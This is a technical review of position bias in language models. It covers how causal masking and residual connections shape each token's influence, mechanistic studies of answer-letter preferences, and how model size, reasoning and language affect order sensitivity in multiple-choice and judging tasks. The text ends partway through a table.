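Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and in each layer every token's state becomes an even average of its own state and those of the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's state is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. The second layer averages again, but now the first token's state is all token 1, the second's is half token 1, and the third's is one third token 1. Token 1 therefore makes up (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, of the third token's new state, compared with 28% for token 2 and 11% for token 3. After a third layer, token 1's share is 79% and token 3's is less than 4%.

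*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calculates how a token's position in a long prompt affects its influence on the last token. Before training, a transformer averages roughly evenly over tokens, because random weights give every pair of tokens a similar attention score. With even averaging, every token has the same influence on the last token after one layer, wherever it is in the prompt.

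With two layers, information from x reaches the last token through some token at z, between x and the end. The last token gives every z the same weight. The token at z has averaged over a stretch of length z, so x has a density of 1/z in its state. Adding up all the routes gives

∫ₓ¹ (1/z) dz = ln(1/x)

With three layers, the density of x in the state at z is (1/z) ln(z/x), and the sum becomes

∫ₓ¹ (1/z) ln(z/x) dz = ½ (ln(1/x))²

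After H layers, the influence is (ln(1/x))^(H−1)/(H−1)!. The table gives its value at two positions and the share of the total influence from the first and last tenths of the prompt.

| Layers | Influence at x = 0.1 | Influence at x = 0.9 | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.0056 | 60% | 0.02% |

After three layers, a token one tenth of the way into the prompt has almost 480 times the influence of a token one tenth of the way from the end. This difference does not depend on the content of the text or on positional encoding.

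Chowdhury compared the theory, with residual connections included, with a 24-layer Qwen2 model that had half a billion parameters and random weights. Influence here means how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would alter the final token's state. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one, and switching off RoPE made almost no difference. However, almost any profile that falls steadily from the start would have a rank correlation close to 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two profiles is more informative, and it was only 0.02. It is the average distance that influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other.

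### What residual connections change

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already proved a more general result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. It doesn't assume even averaging, so it also covers trained attention, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds. In a network with a causal mask and no residual connections, the first token's share of the influence on every other token approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text. This happens because at each layer, every later token gives some weight to earlier tokens, while the first token can draw only on itself. After enough layers, almost all the information at any token traces back to the first. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this effect but doesn't prevent it.

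Positional encoding has the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues find that when the attention score falls by m for each token of distance, as in ALiBi, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. For 24 layers, that is 37 places with m = 0.5 and 228 places with m = 0.1. A larger m moves this position towards the end of the prompt, while more layers move it towards the start.

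Trained models with dozens of layers don't show this collapse, and the most likely reason is the residual connection. Suppose each layer gives a weight of α to attention and 1 − α to the token's own state. If we trace information back from the last token, at each layer it stays at the same position with probability 1 − α and otherwise jumps to a random position at or before its current one. The chance that it never jumps in H layers is (1 − α)^H, and all of that influence belongs to the last token.

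For a long prompt in a 24-layer model with an α of 0.1, the last token keeps 8% of the influence. The first tenth of the prompt has 43%, a tenth in the middle has about 5%, and the last tenth, excluding the final token, has about 2%. With an α of 0.5, the last token keeps less than a ten-millionth of the influence, and the profile is again nearly all primacy.

In the U-shape that Chowdhury describes, the right-hand side is a single token, the last one, and influence never rises before it. In a judge's prompt, that token usually belongs to an instruction or a marker such as "Answer:", not to a candidate. The untrained network therefore gives more influence to candidates listed early, and a bias towards later candidates must have another cause, such as positional encoding or training.

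Training does seem to widen the peak in influence at the end of the input. In the pretrained version of the same Qwen2 model, this peak covered the last 10% to 15% of tokens. Unlike the untrained network, the pretrained model also had sharp peaks where one document ended and the next began. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the low influence of the middle. This may be because the next word in a text usually depends most on the words just before it, so a model trained to predict the next word should learn to rely on them.

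Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the weight of attention in each layer instead of assuming a constant weight. They compared the size of the attention step's output with the size of the state it was added to, then calculated how much influence each position should have. They studied ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, on up to three text collections.

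The predicted profiles were broad and often U-shaped, like the measured ones. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.09 of the prompt's length. Leaving out the residual connections raised it to 0.62, and giving attention a fixed weight of one half raised it to 0.60. When the attention step was strengthened or weakened in six models, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

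Without residual connections, the theory places nearly all the influence on the first token, so a distance of 0.62 means the measured influence was, on average, about 62% of the way through the prompt. In these models, the end of the prompt had slightly more influence than the start, despite the causal mask.

Herasimchyk and colleagues find that the collapse onto the first token is avoidable and depends on how strongly the layers weight attention relative to the residual connection. Later tokens keep some influence if the weights given to attention have a finite sum over infinitely many layers; otherwise, everything still collapses onto the first token. A constant weight, however small, has an infinite sum, so a residual connection alone doesn't prevent the collapse.

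As Chowdhury points out, these predictions rely on weights measured in trained models. For the models with RoPE, they also use average attention patterns from real text. They describe well how information moves through a trained model, but they can't show how much of the pattern comes from the model's design and how much from training.

### Influence is not yet preference

A measure of influence gives the size of a token's effect on the final state. It doesn't give the direction. If the first answer has more influence on a judge, its strengths should count for more, but so should its mistakes. The difference is clearer in a simple model of the verdict:

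log-odds of choosing the first = w₁q₁ − w₂q₂ + g

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two answers, positive for good answers and negative for bad ones, w₁ and w₂ are the influence of each slot, and g is the order term from earlier sections. If both answers have the same quality q, the log-odds are (w₁ − w₂)q + g. If w₁ is larger than w₂ and g is zero, the judge favours the first of two equally good answers and the second of two equally bad ones. A judge that favours the first slot whatever it contains must have a positive g, and the theories of influence do not cover g.

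A swap test on pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers could separate the two. Neither theory paper attempts this. Chowdhury states that the measure of influence does not measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing a choice, though only in small artificial networks. They trained the networks to find the label of a target among eight labelled items. In the test, two identical copies of the target appeared at different positions, and only one copy's label counted as correct. A network with no preference should do equally well whichever copy has the correct label. When the training data had no position bias, the networks tended to favour the earlier copy, and adding layers strengthened this tendency. Positional encoding reduced it.

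The networks produced a U-shape only when they had positional encoding and the training data always put the answer first or last. With the causal mask alone, they learned to prefer the first position but not the last. The mask seems to make some preferences easier to learn than others, but the training data determine which preferences are useful to learn.

### Position stored in the hidden state

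In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between the mask and performance in a full-sized model. They gave Mistral 7B a list of 50 pairs of strings and asked it for the partner of one string. The model did worst when the right pair was in the middle of the list.

The researchers then changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to one another, as if that pair came first. They measured attention in layers 15 to 20, which they left unchanged. Attention to the correct pair and accuracy both increased at every position, and accuracy in the middle of the list rose almost to the level at the start. Giving the pair the position numbers of the last pair in the list helped less, and giving it those of the first pair made performance worse if the pair was near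 the end.

Since the later layers were unchanged, the hidden states must have carried the effect forward. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask leaves a record of position in those states. Tokens that can't draw on the pairs before them also contain less irrelevant material, which could also explain the improvement by making the right pair easier to find.

Individual numbers in the hidden state provide more direct evidence. Yu and colleagues averaged Mistral's hidden states over 2,000 random strings and found some numbers that rose or fell steadily with position. Models without positional encoding also had such numbers. Subtracting a constant from one of these numbers in the tokens of a single pair greatly increased attention to that pair. Scaling one such number improved results on a "lost in the middle" test by up to 15.2%.

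This shows that a model's record of position can affect whether it finds a string, but not that the record makes a judge prefer one of two answers it has read in full. The list contained only one correct pair, so the model didn't have to weigh it against another.

### Preferences learned from text

The causal mask treats all symbols alike, so it can't explain why a model would prefer the letter A to another label in the same position. Training could create that preference if A is common in ordinary text or is often the correct answer in exam questions.

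Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of position bias in GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. They tested the models on five datasets of questions whose correct answer was never A. GPT-2 Large still answered A at least 97.6% of the time on every dataset, and GPT-2 Small did so 32% to 63% of the time. The bias persisted when the questions consisted of random words or characters, especially in the two largest versions.

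Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which adds stored vectors to the hidden state. Li and Gao identified the next tokens that these vectors make more likely. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector they identified as a source of the bias raises the probability of "a", "an", "another", "something", "A" and "the". In GPT-2 Small, one such vector raises the probability of "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", which often begin sentences. These two models may therefore have answered A partly because "A" is a common word, which a model could learn without seeing any exams. In GPT-2 Large, the tokens include "A", "An" and "Aires", so the vector in that model seems to promote the letter itself.

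Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, also gave more weight to the "A" in the prompt than to the correct letter. Since A always labelled the first option, the extra weight could be due to the letter or to the option's position.

Li and Gao then edited the vectors, and GPT-2 Small answered every ARC-Challenge question correctly, which is far beyond the normal ability of a model with 124 million parameters. Their formula subtracts the direction for "A" and adds eight times the direction for the correct letter, so the edit appears to supply the answer. The result shows that these vectors can control which letter the model picks, but not that GPT-2 would have answered correctly without the bias.

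Common numbers may have a similar effect. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, checked the code behind the 2023 study in which ChatGPT favoured categories near the top of a list. The code shuffled the categories but numbered them in order, so the first was always "Label 1". Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, and a preference for them would look like primacy. But such a preference can't explain the results of Lin and colleagues, who reversed the numbers.

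None of these studies counts how often each letter is the correct answer in training data. The comparison of model sizes by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues is evidence against a simple link between that frequency and the letters a model favours.

Models also skew answer positions when they write questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, ten language models wrote questions with four options. Llama models most often put the correct answer at A when testing school subjects, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to use B, and Gemini models used B and C. Nearly all the models underused D. Training a new model on such questions without shuffling the options would pass on the skew.

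The researchers also found signs that a model settles on the correct answer's position before it writes the options. They trained a small classifier to predict that position using only the hidden states from the question, and it did better than guessing for every model tested. These models were instructed to balance the answers across a set of questions, so the states may partly have reflected which letters were due next.

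To test whether these states affect the answer's position, the researchers took the average state for questions with the answer at B and subtracted the average for those with the answer at A. They added this difference to the states of Llama 3.2 3B while it wrote 200 questions that would otherwise have had their answer at A. With the best choice of layer and token, just over 22% of the answers moved to B, so the hidden state has some control over the position. Position bias may work differently in a judge, which doesn't have to decide where to put the answer.

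### Testing the explanations on other models

If the mask and residual connections determined which position a model favours, models with the same design should favour the same position. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both use a causal mask, RoPE and residual connections. The models answered 2,000 questions in each of five languages, with the one relevant text placed first, in the middle or last among irrelevant ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts with no hints about which text was relevant.

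| Language | Qwen, first | Qwen, middle | Qwen, last | Llama, first | Llama, middle | Llama, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

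Llama did best with the relevant text first in every language, scoring up to 8.5 points higher than with it last. The table gives little support for Menschikov and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen favours late positions. Qwen scored higher with the relevant text last than first by half a point or less in three languages and by 2.4 points in Hindi, but it scored 1.3 points lower in Vietnamese. Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point to one point, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

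The late preference is clearer in the averages over three kinds of prompt. But one kind marked every text as irrelevant and told the model to say it had no answer if no text was relevant enough, so the averages also depend on how closely each model followed that instruction. It is safer to conclude that Llama had a clear primacy effect and Qwen had little or none. That difference is still a problem for any theory in which the models' shared design determines the bias.

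The direction of position bias varies among judge models and can change with the prompt's layout. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B favoured opposite ends of the same rubrics, and DeepSeek V3.1 changed its favoured slot when the article moved. Depth doesn't explain the direction either. The larger versions of both GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 leaned less towards the first line of the rubric than the smaller ones, although more layers should strengthen the bias towards earlier text.

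The size of the bias can also vary within one model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small version of Gemma 4 two documents that each recommended a different option, such as the project management methods Agile and Waterfall. Each pair of words appeared in four versions, which swapped the order of the documents and the word each one recommended. The model had to choose one of the two words, so the experiment measures a preference between candidates.

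The model favoured the first document in all ten formats. The order term g ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 depending on the wording, although the disagreement stayed the same. With no other preference, the model would choose the first document's word 54% of the time at the lowest g and 71% at the highest. The network was identical throughout, so its design alone can't determine the size of the bias.

Fitch also tested whether copying explained the primacy effect. If both documents contained a phrase such as "is Agile" or "is Waterfall", the model might just repeat the word that first followed "is". Removing the phrase should then weaken primacy. With neutral headings, primacy increased instead, and g rose from 0.49 to 0.88. When the headings presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a team update, g fell from 0.68 to 0.57, a change that could be due to chance.

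This is good evidence against copying triggered by that short phrase, at least in this model. It doesn't rule out other kinds of copying, since Fitch observed only the model's answers, not its internal workings. The sample was also small, with 13 word pairs, all from project management. In one format without the phrase, the way the documents presented their sources had about four times the effect of their order.

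Primacy can also arise in networks without attention. Morita trained state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, to remember lists of up to 256 random numbers. The models recognised numbers from the start of the list best. An LSTM, an older kind of network that also has a fixed-size memory, did equally well at all positions. Random numbers contain no human habits to copy, so the primacy must come from the way a state-space model stores a sequence or learns this task. A transformer solved the task perfectly, so any uneven influence of position did not reduce its accuracy there.

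Order sensitivity can also occur without a causal mask. Laya is a model with 421 million parameters that scores all the options at once instead of writing an answer. In its encoder, the part that reads the text, tokens can draw on text both before and after them. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) tested Laya on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options, using every rotation of the 3- and 5-option lists and six random orders of the 12-option lists. The answer changed in at least one order for 25.8% of the questions. The share was 54% among the third of questions where Laya was least confident and 8% among the third where it was most confident.

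Laya also favours some positions over others when the options are identical. Its developers note in the code that the scores of five identical options can differ by 3.59, which makes the most favoured position about 36 times as likely as the least favoured one before the model adjusts its confidence. Training normally presents options in the order the question lists them, so the model can learn such a preference from the position information that RoPE provides.

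Khan and Logesh L then trained Laya further on 2,818 examples written by another language model. They compared a fixed order of options, a shuffled order and a parallel layout, which gives all options the same position numbers and stops them from attending to one another.

| Version of Laya | Questions whose answer changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Further training, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
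| Further training, shuffled order | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Further training, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement from shuffled training came from the extra examples. Training in a fixed order lowered the rate by 14.4 points, and shuffling lowered it by another 4.2. The trained model was much more accurate, so there were probably fewer uncertain questions where order could decide the answer. The parallel layout withholds the information about order instead of training the model to ignore it. It left almost no order sensitivity and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

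## Whether larger models are less affected

Laya changed its answer most often on the questions where it was least confident. Larger models tend to know more answers, so order should change fewer of their choices. Researchers often make the stronger claim that scale reduces position bias. That is true only if measured gaps shrink as models grow, the change reflects a weaker preference for certain positions and not just higher accuracy, and the improvement extends to tasks other than multiple choice.

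### From 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues compared eight models. Five are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The others are DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion), DeepSeek V4 (1.6 trillion) and GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published. They moved the correct option to each of the four positions in about 14,000 MMLU questions. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, with no demonstrations or with five. The table gives the answer-moving gap in percentage points.

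| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
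| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Most of the drop is between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, where the average falls from 20.7 to 5.4. Above that size, the averages range from 3.8 to 8.2 with no steady trend, and the 235-billion-parameter model does worse than the 8-billion one.

Much of the early fall comes from one result. With five examples and direct answers, the smallest model scored 56.9 points lower when the correct option was at B than when it was at A. Excluding that type of prompt, the averages are 8.6 for the smallest model, 5.1 for Qwen3 8B and 5.1 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may add their own bias, because their correct answers may be unevenly spread across the letters. If so, the 56.9-point gap partly measures how readily a small model copies its examples.

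The 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 3 and 22 billion, respectively). When the Qwen3 models are ranked by parameters in use, their averages are 20.7, 8.2, 5.4, 6.6 and 3.8, which is closer to a steady decline. Five models are too few to show that this is the right way to measure size.

Step-by-step reasoning often made more difference than size. Without examples, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap for six of the eight models and lowered the average across all eight from 8.0 to 3.5 points. GPT-5.2's gap stayed the same and DeepSeek V3.2's rose. The smallest model had a gap of 5.1 points when it reasoned first, less than half that of the 235B model answering directly. With reasoning and five examples, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap of any model.

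Li and colleagues also ran the two DeepSeek models with thinking mode switched on. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy became more even across positions. DeepSeek V4 already had little position bias, and its accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that thinking models are "almost immune" to position bias, but two very large models are weak evidence for such a general claim. They did not test small models with the same kind of training.

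They repeated the multiple-choice test in four other languages, with step-by-step reasoning and 1,425 questions per language. The last column of the table covers a different task, in which the models answered a question from 20 documents and the researchers moved the one document that contained the answer.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish | Average | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
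| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

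GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, slightly larger than the smallest Qwen3 model's, and its average over the four languages is the same as Qwen3 8B's. Qwen3 32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in each of the other three. Samples of this size could produce a gap of a point or two by chance, but not gaps of 20 or 30. A model can therefore look stable in English and still be very sensitive to order in another language.

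With 20 documents, the gap between the best and worst of the five positions halves between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and then hardly changes. The gap in the larger models is not much bigger than chance could produce. With only 500 questions per language, if moving the document changed whether the answer was right on a random 10% of them, the best and worst positions would differ by about 2 points by chance. The task also tests retrieval rather than preference between candidates.

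Thinking mode also made accuracy more even across positions here. DeepSeek V3.2 did better with thinking on 65 questions, and the researchers looked for the errors it had corrected. In 38% of those cases, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had overlooked the most relevant document. They found no clear explanation for the rest.

### The same habit with a smaller gap

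A smaller gap doesn't have to mean a weaker preference. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks A on all the others. If the correct option is always at A, the model gets everything right, because its knowledge and its habit lead to the same letter. If the correct option is anywhere else, its accuracy is k. So

gap = 1 − k

Suppose two models always pick A when they don't know the answer. If the smaller model knows 50% of the answers and the larger one knows 90%, their gaps are 0.5 and 0.1. By this measure the larger model's bias is four fifths lower, even though both models guess in the same way.

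The formula from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that splits overall bias into two factors also has a version for the gap, if each question appears in every rotation of its options:

gap = flip rate × lean

The lean is the gap calculated only on the questions whose answer changes. In the example, the flip rate is 1 − k and the lean is 1 for both models, so the gap falls only because the flip rate falls.

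Accuracy also limits how many answers can change. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer across its K rotations, so with an average accuracy of a, at most a fraction K(1 − a) of the questions can flip. A model that averages 95% on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, and its gap can't exceed 20 points, however strong its position bias.

The researchers tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy with its flip rate and with how unevenly its changing answers were spread across the option letters. Accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the flip rate but only −0.33 with the unevenness. Within individual benchmarks, the median correlation between accuracy and unevenness was −0.39. More accurate models therefore differ mainly in changing their answers on fewer questions, though they also lean somewhat less towards particular letters.

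The upper limit on flips doesn't explain the whole correlation between accuracy and flip rate. With four options, the limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, yet the correlation in that range was still −0.88. Flips were most common when a model gave its top two options similar probabilities. On a typical benchmark, the gap between those probabilities was smaller for a random flipped question than for a random stable one about 85% of the time. More accurate models probably have fewer questions with such small gaps.

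These results relate order sensitivity to accuracy, not directly to size. Zhang gives figures for four vision-language models on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. The table shows each model's accuracy, the share of its answers that changed when the options were reordered, and the number of changes per 100 errors made with the options in their original order.

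| Model size | ScienceQA accuracy | Changed | Per 100 errors | CV-Bench accuracy | Changed | Per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 86.7% | 11.2% | 84 | 79.7% | 12.7% | 63 |
| 4B | 92.5% | 5.9% | 79 | 85.0% | 6.3% | 42 |
| 7B | 87.7% | 9.0% | 73 | 78.6% | 7.3% | 34 |
| 8B | 94.6% | 4.9% | 91 | 85.6% | 5.3% | 37 |

On ScienceQA, the 8B model changed fewer than half as many answers as the 2B model, but it also made fewer than half as many errors, so higher accuracy could account for the entire improvement. On CV-Bench, changes fell by 58% and errors by only 29%, so something besides accuracy improved. The 7B model, although larger than the 4B model, was less accurate and changed more answers on both tests.

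Another way to reveal a model's position bias is to hide the question, which makes it harder for the model to use its knowledge. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last option when it saw only the options of law questions. The researchers also moved the correct option through all four positions with the questions hidden. If position alone determined the answers, the four accuracies would add up to 100%, because each would be the rate at which the model picks that position. In one set of results they added up to 143%. Some correct options were recognisable even without the question, so hiding it doesn't completely separate position bias from knowledge.

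### When accuracy is too high to detect bias

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) looked for the range of accuracy in which position bias can be detected. Tamba tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, with every possible order of the options. Tamba publicly preregistered the predictions before seeing half of the data.

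Bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Other variation obscured the pattern below that range, and models made too few errors to reveal one above it. According to Tamba, all frontier models score above this range on MMLU, so bias cannot be measured there, and a failure to find it does not show that the models are unbiased.

The upper limit of 95% depends on the size of the test. Tamba made 24,000 calls, which comes to about 50 questions per model and subject if each question ran once in each of the 24 orders. A model with 96% accuracy would typically get only two of those 50 wrong. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions, enough to measure a gap as small as GPT-5.2's 3.6 points. A larger test can detect a small gap in a very accurate model, but it can't show whether the gap is small because the position bias is weak or because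 the model rarely has to guess.

The same problem arises with newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions with one-letter answers. It compared how often answers changed between two different orders with how often they changed between two identical runs.

| Model | Different order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.0% | 16.8% |
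| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers after reordering than on a rerun. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed any answers in either case. We would expect that from an unbiased model, but also from a model that has a strong position preference and can answer nearly every question correctly.

### Judging, classification and video

Increasing model size might reduce position bias less in judging than in multiple choice. A larger model can answer more exam questions correctly, so the order of the options is likely to affect fewer of its choices. A larger judge may detect finer differences between two texts, but two good answers can still be nearly equal in quality, so their order could still affect the verdict.

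The judging results are mixed. In the swap tests by Shi and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version on both benchmarks, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was more consistent than either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the larger GPT-OSS judge was less biased than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma 3 judge was more biased. Ebadian and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 reversed its choice between sound and flawed experiments more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

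The larger of Seo's two image judges had a much weaker preference for the first image than the smaller one, but its order sensitivity was lower by a much smaller proportion. A study that reported only one of these measures would give a misleading idea of the effect of size.

Model size is an equally poor guide to order sensitivity in classification. Among the ten recent models that graded film reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often than the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in all three tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro flipped more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash. The task can matter more than the model. In Zhang's tests with random orders, reordering changed 5.0% of answers about everyday photographs, 10.6% about pet breeds and 24.4% about land types in satellite images. These rates span almost 20 points, compared with about 7 between the most and least stable of the four models in the earlier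 table.

Tests on video provide better evidence that larger models are less affected by position. In *Video-LevelGauge*, Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed a short clip at ten positions among nine other videos and asked 1,177 multiple-choice questions about it. They divided the accuracy at each position by the model's accuracy when it saw the clip alone, then took the difference between the best and worst positions. Dividing by the clip-alone accuracy partly corrects for differences in skill. If anything, the measure puts larger models at a disadvantage, because a weak model's accuracy has less room to fall before it reaches the level of guessing.

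The difference between the best and worst of ten positions fell from 12.4 points for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 9.1 for the 72B version, and from 6.3 to 3.7 for the same two sizes of LLaVA-Video. For InternVL3, it was 8.0 for the 8B model, 2.7 for the 9B model and 3.9 for the 78B model. A difference of a few points would appear even without any bias, so the 9B and 78B models may not really differ. But the drop between 8B and 9B is too large to attribute to one billion extra parameters. The 9B model was also slightly less accurate than the 8B one on the clip alone, so higher accuracy can't explain the drop either.

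When the models had to describe a scene in their own words, InternVL3's difference fell from 8.2 points at 8B to 4.8 at 38B, but Qwen2.5-VL's stayed at about 9 points between 7B and 32B. This part had only 120 questions. Like the test with 20 documents, the video benchmark measures whether a model uses material in every position equally. A larger model could get better at that and still prefer the first of two answers.

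Tests with spoken questions give only weak support for the idea that larger models are less affected. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, gave nine models spoken versions of MMLU questions, with the options in their usual order or reversed. One measure compares how scattered a model's answers are in each order. The difference was 0.221 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.173 for the full Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two sizes of Gemma 3n were almost the same, at 0.225 and 0.214. This measure can miss changed answers, because a model's answers can be equally scattered in both orders and still differ.

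Wei and colleagues also report that agreement between the two orders was typically below chance, even for larger models. This is probably an error in how they compared the answers. With one English voice, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 82% of the questions right in the usual order and 80% in the reverse, so it must have chosen the correct option both times on more than 60% of them. The researchers seem to have compared the letters of the answers instead of their content. Reversing the list turns a correct A into a correct D, so a model that always chose the same answer would show no agreement.

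### Comparing models at equal difficulty

Testing whether larger models have a weaker position preference requires questions that are equally hard for each model. On the same exam, a small model may guess on half the questions and a large one on a tenth. A fairer comparison would give each model questions on which its accuracy averages, say, 70% across the four positions. In the earlier example, both models would then guess on 40% of the questions and have a gap of 40 points, which correctly reflects their equally strong preferences. A smaller gap for the larger model would be evidence of a weaker preference.

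The experimenter would have to select the questions using separate runs. Otherwise, a question might count as hard for a model only because order had led it to a wrong answer. The harder set for a strong model may also contain more questions with a wrong answer key. A model that consistently gives the correct answer to such a question would be marked wrong in every order. This would lower its measured accuracy even though it wasn't guessing, and its gap would look too small for that accuracy.

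Another option is to compare the models on the same questions, but only those where they are about equally uncertain, judging by the probabilities of their two leading options. This works only if similar probabilities mean similar uncertainty in both models. For judges, the equivalent is to measure how much better one answer must be before swapping the order no longer changes the winner, which requires pairs with known differences in quality.

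Comparisons between models also have to subtract repeat noise, since it varies from model to model. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle both text and images, subtracts it.

Even with difficulty held fixed, comparing released models would not isolate the effect of size. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Scale* that models with the same family name can differ in their training data, their later alignment training and even the language model they are built on. When they compared 19 vision-language models in four families, category by category, the larger model did better in about 75% of comparisons. But the 4B version of Gemma 3 beat the 27B version by 39 points on questions about basic economics. A larger model may therefore guess more often on a particular task, which would give position more influence. Saxena and colleagues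 suggest training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe, which would also be the cleanest way to test whether size reduces position bias.

If a larger model changes fewer answers when the order changes, someone choosing a model for a particular job does not need to know why. Its results on that job depend less on order, even if the reason is that it knows more of the answers. The right measure is therefore the flip rate on a sample of the real task, in the language of the task. GPT-5.2's results in Chinese are a good reason not to estimate that rate from a model's size or its English scores.

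## Effects of instruction tuning and of reasoning before answering

Models of the same size can differ in their training and in whether they reason before answering. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows the effect of instruction tuning most clearly. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers can run the same model with and without it.

### Base models and their tuned versions

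In an early comparison, Zheng and colleagues moved the correct answers in MMLU to position A, then to B, C and D. Falcon 40B's accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 64.8% across the four positions, while the instruction-tuned version's ranged from 38.3% to 69.1%. Tuning therefore widened the gap from 19.6 to 30.8 points, and the favoured position changed from C to D. Accuracy with the answers in their published order stayed almost the same, at 51.8% before tuning and 51.5% after.

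Other pairs changed in different ways. The table shows RStd, the spread of the recalls, for five base models and their tuned versions, tested without demonstrations.

| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | ARC, base | ARC, tuned | CommonsenseQA, base | CommonsenseQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
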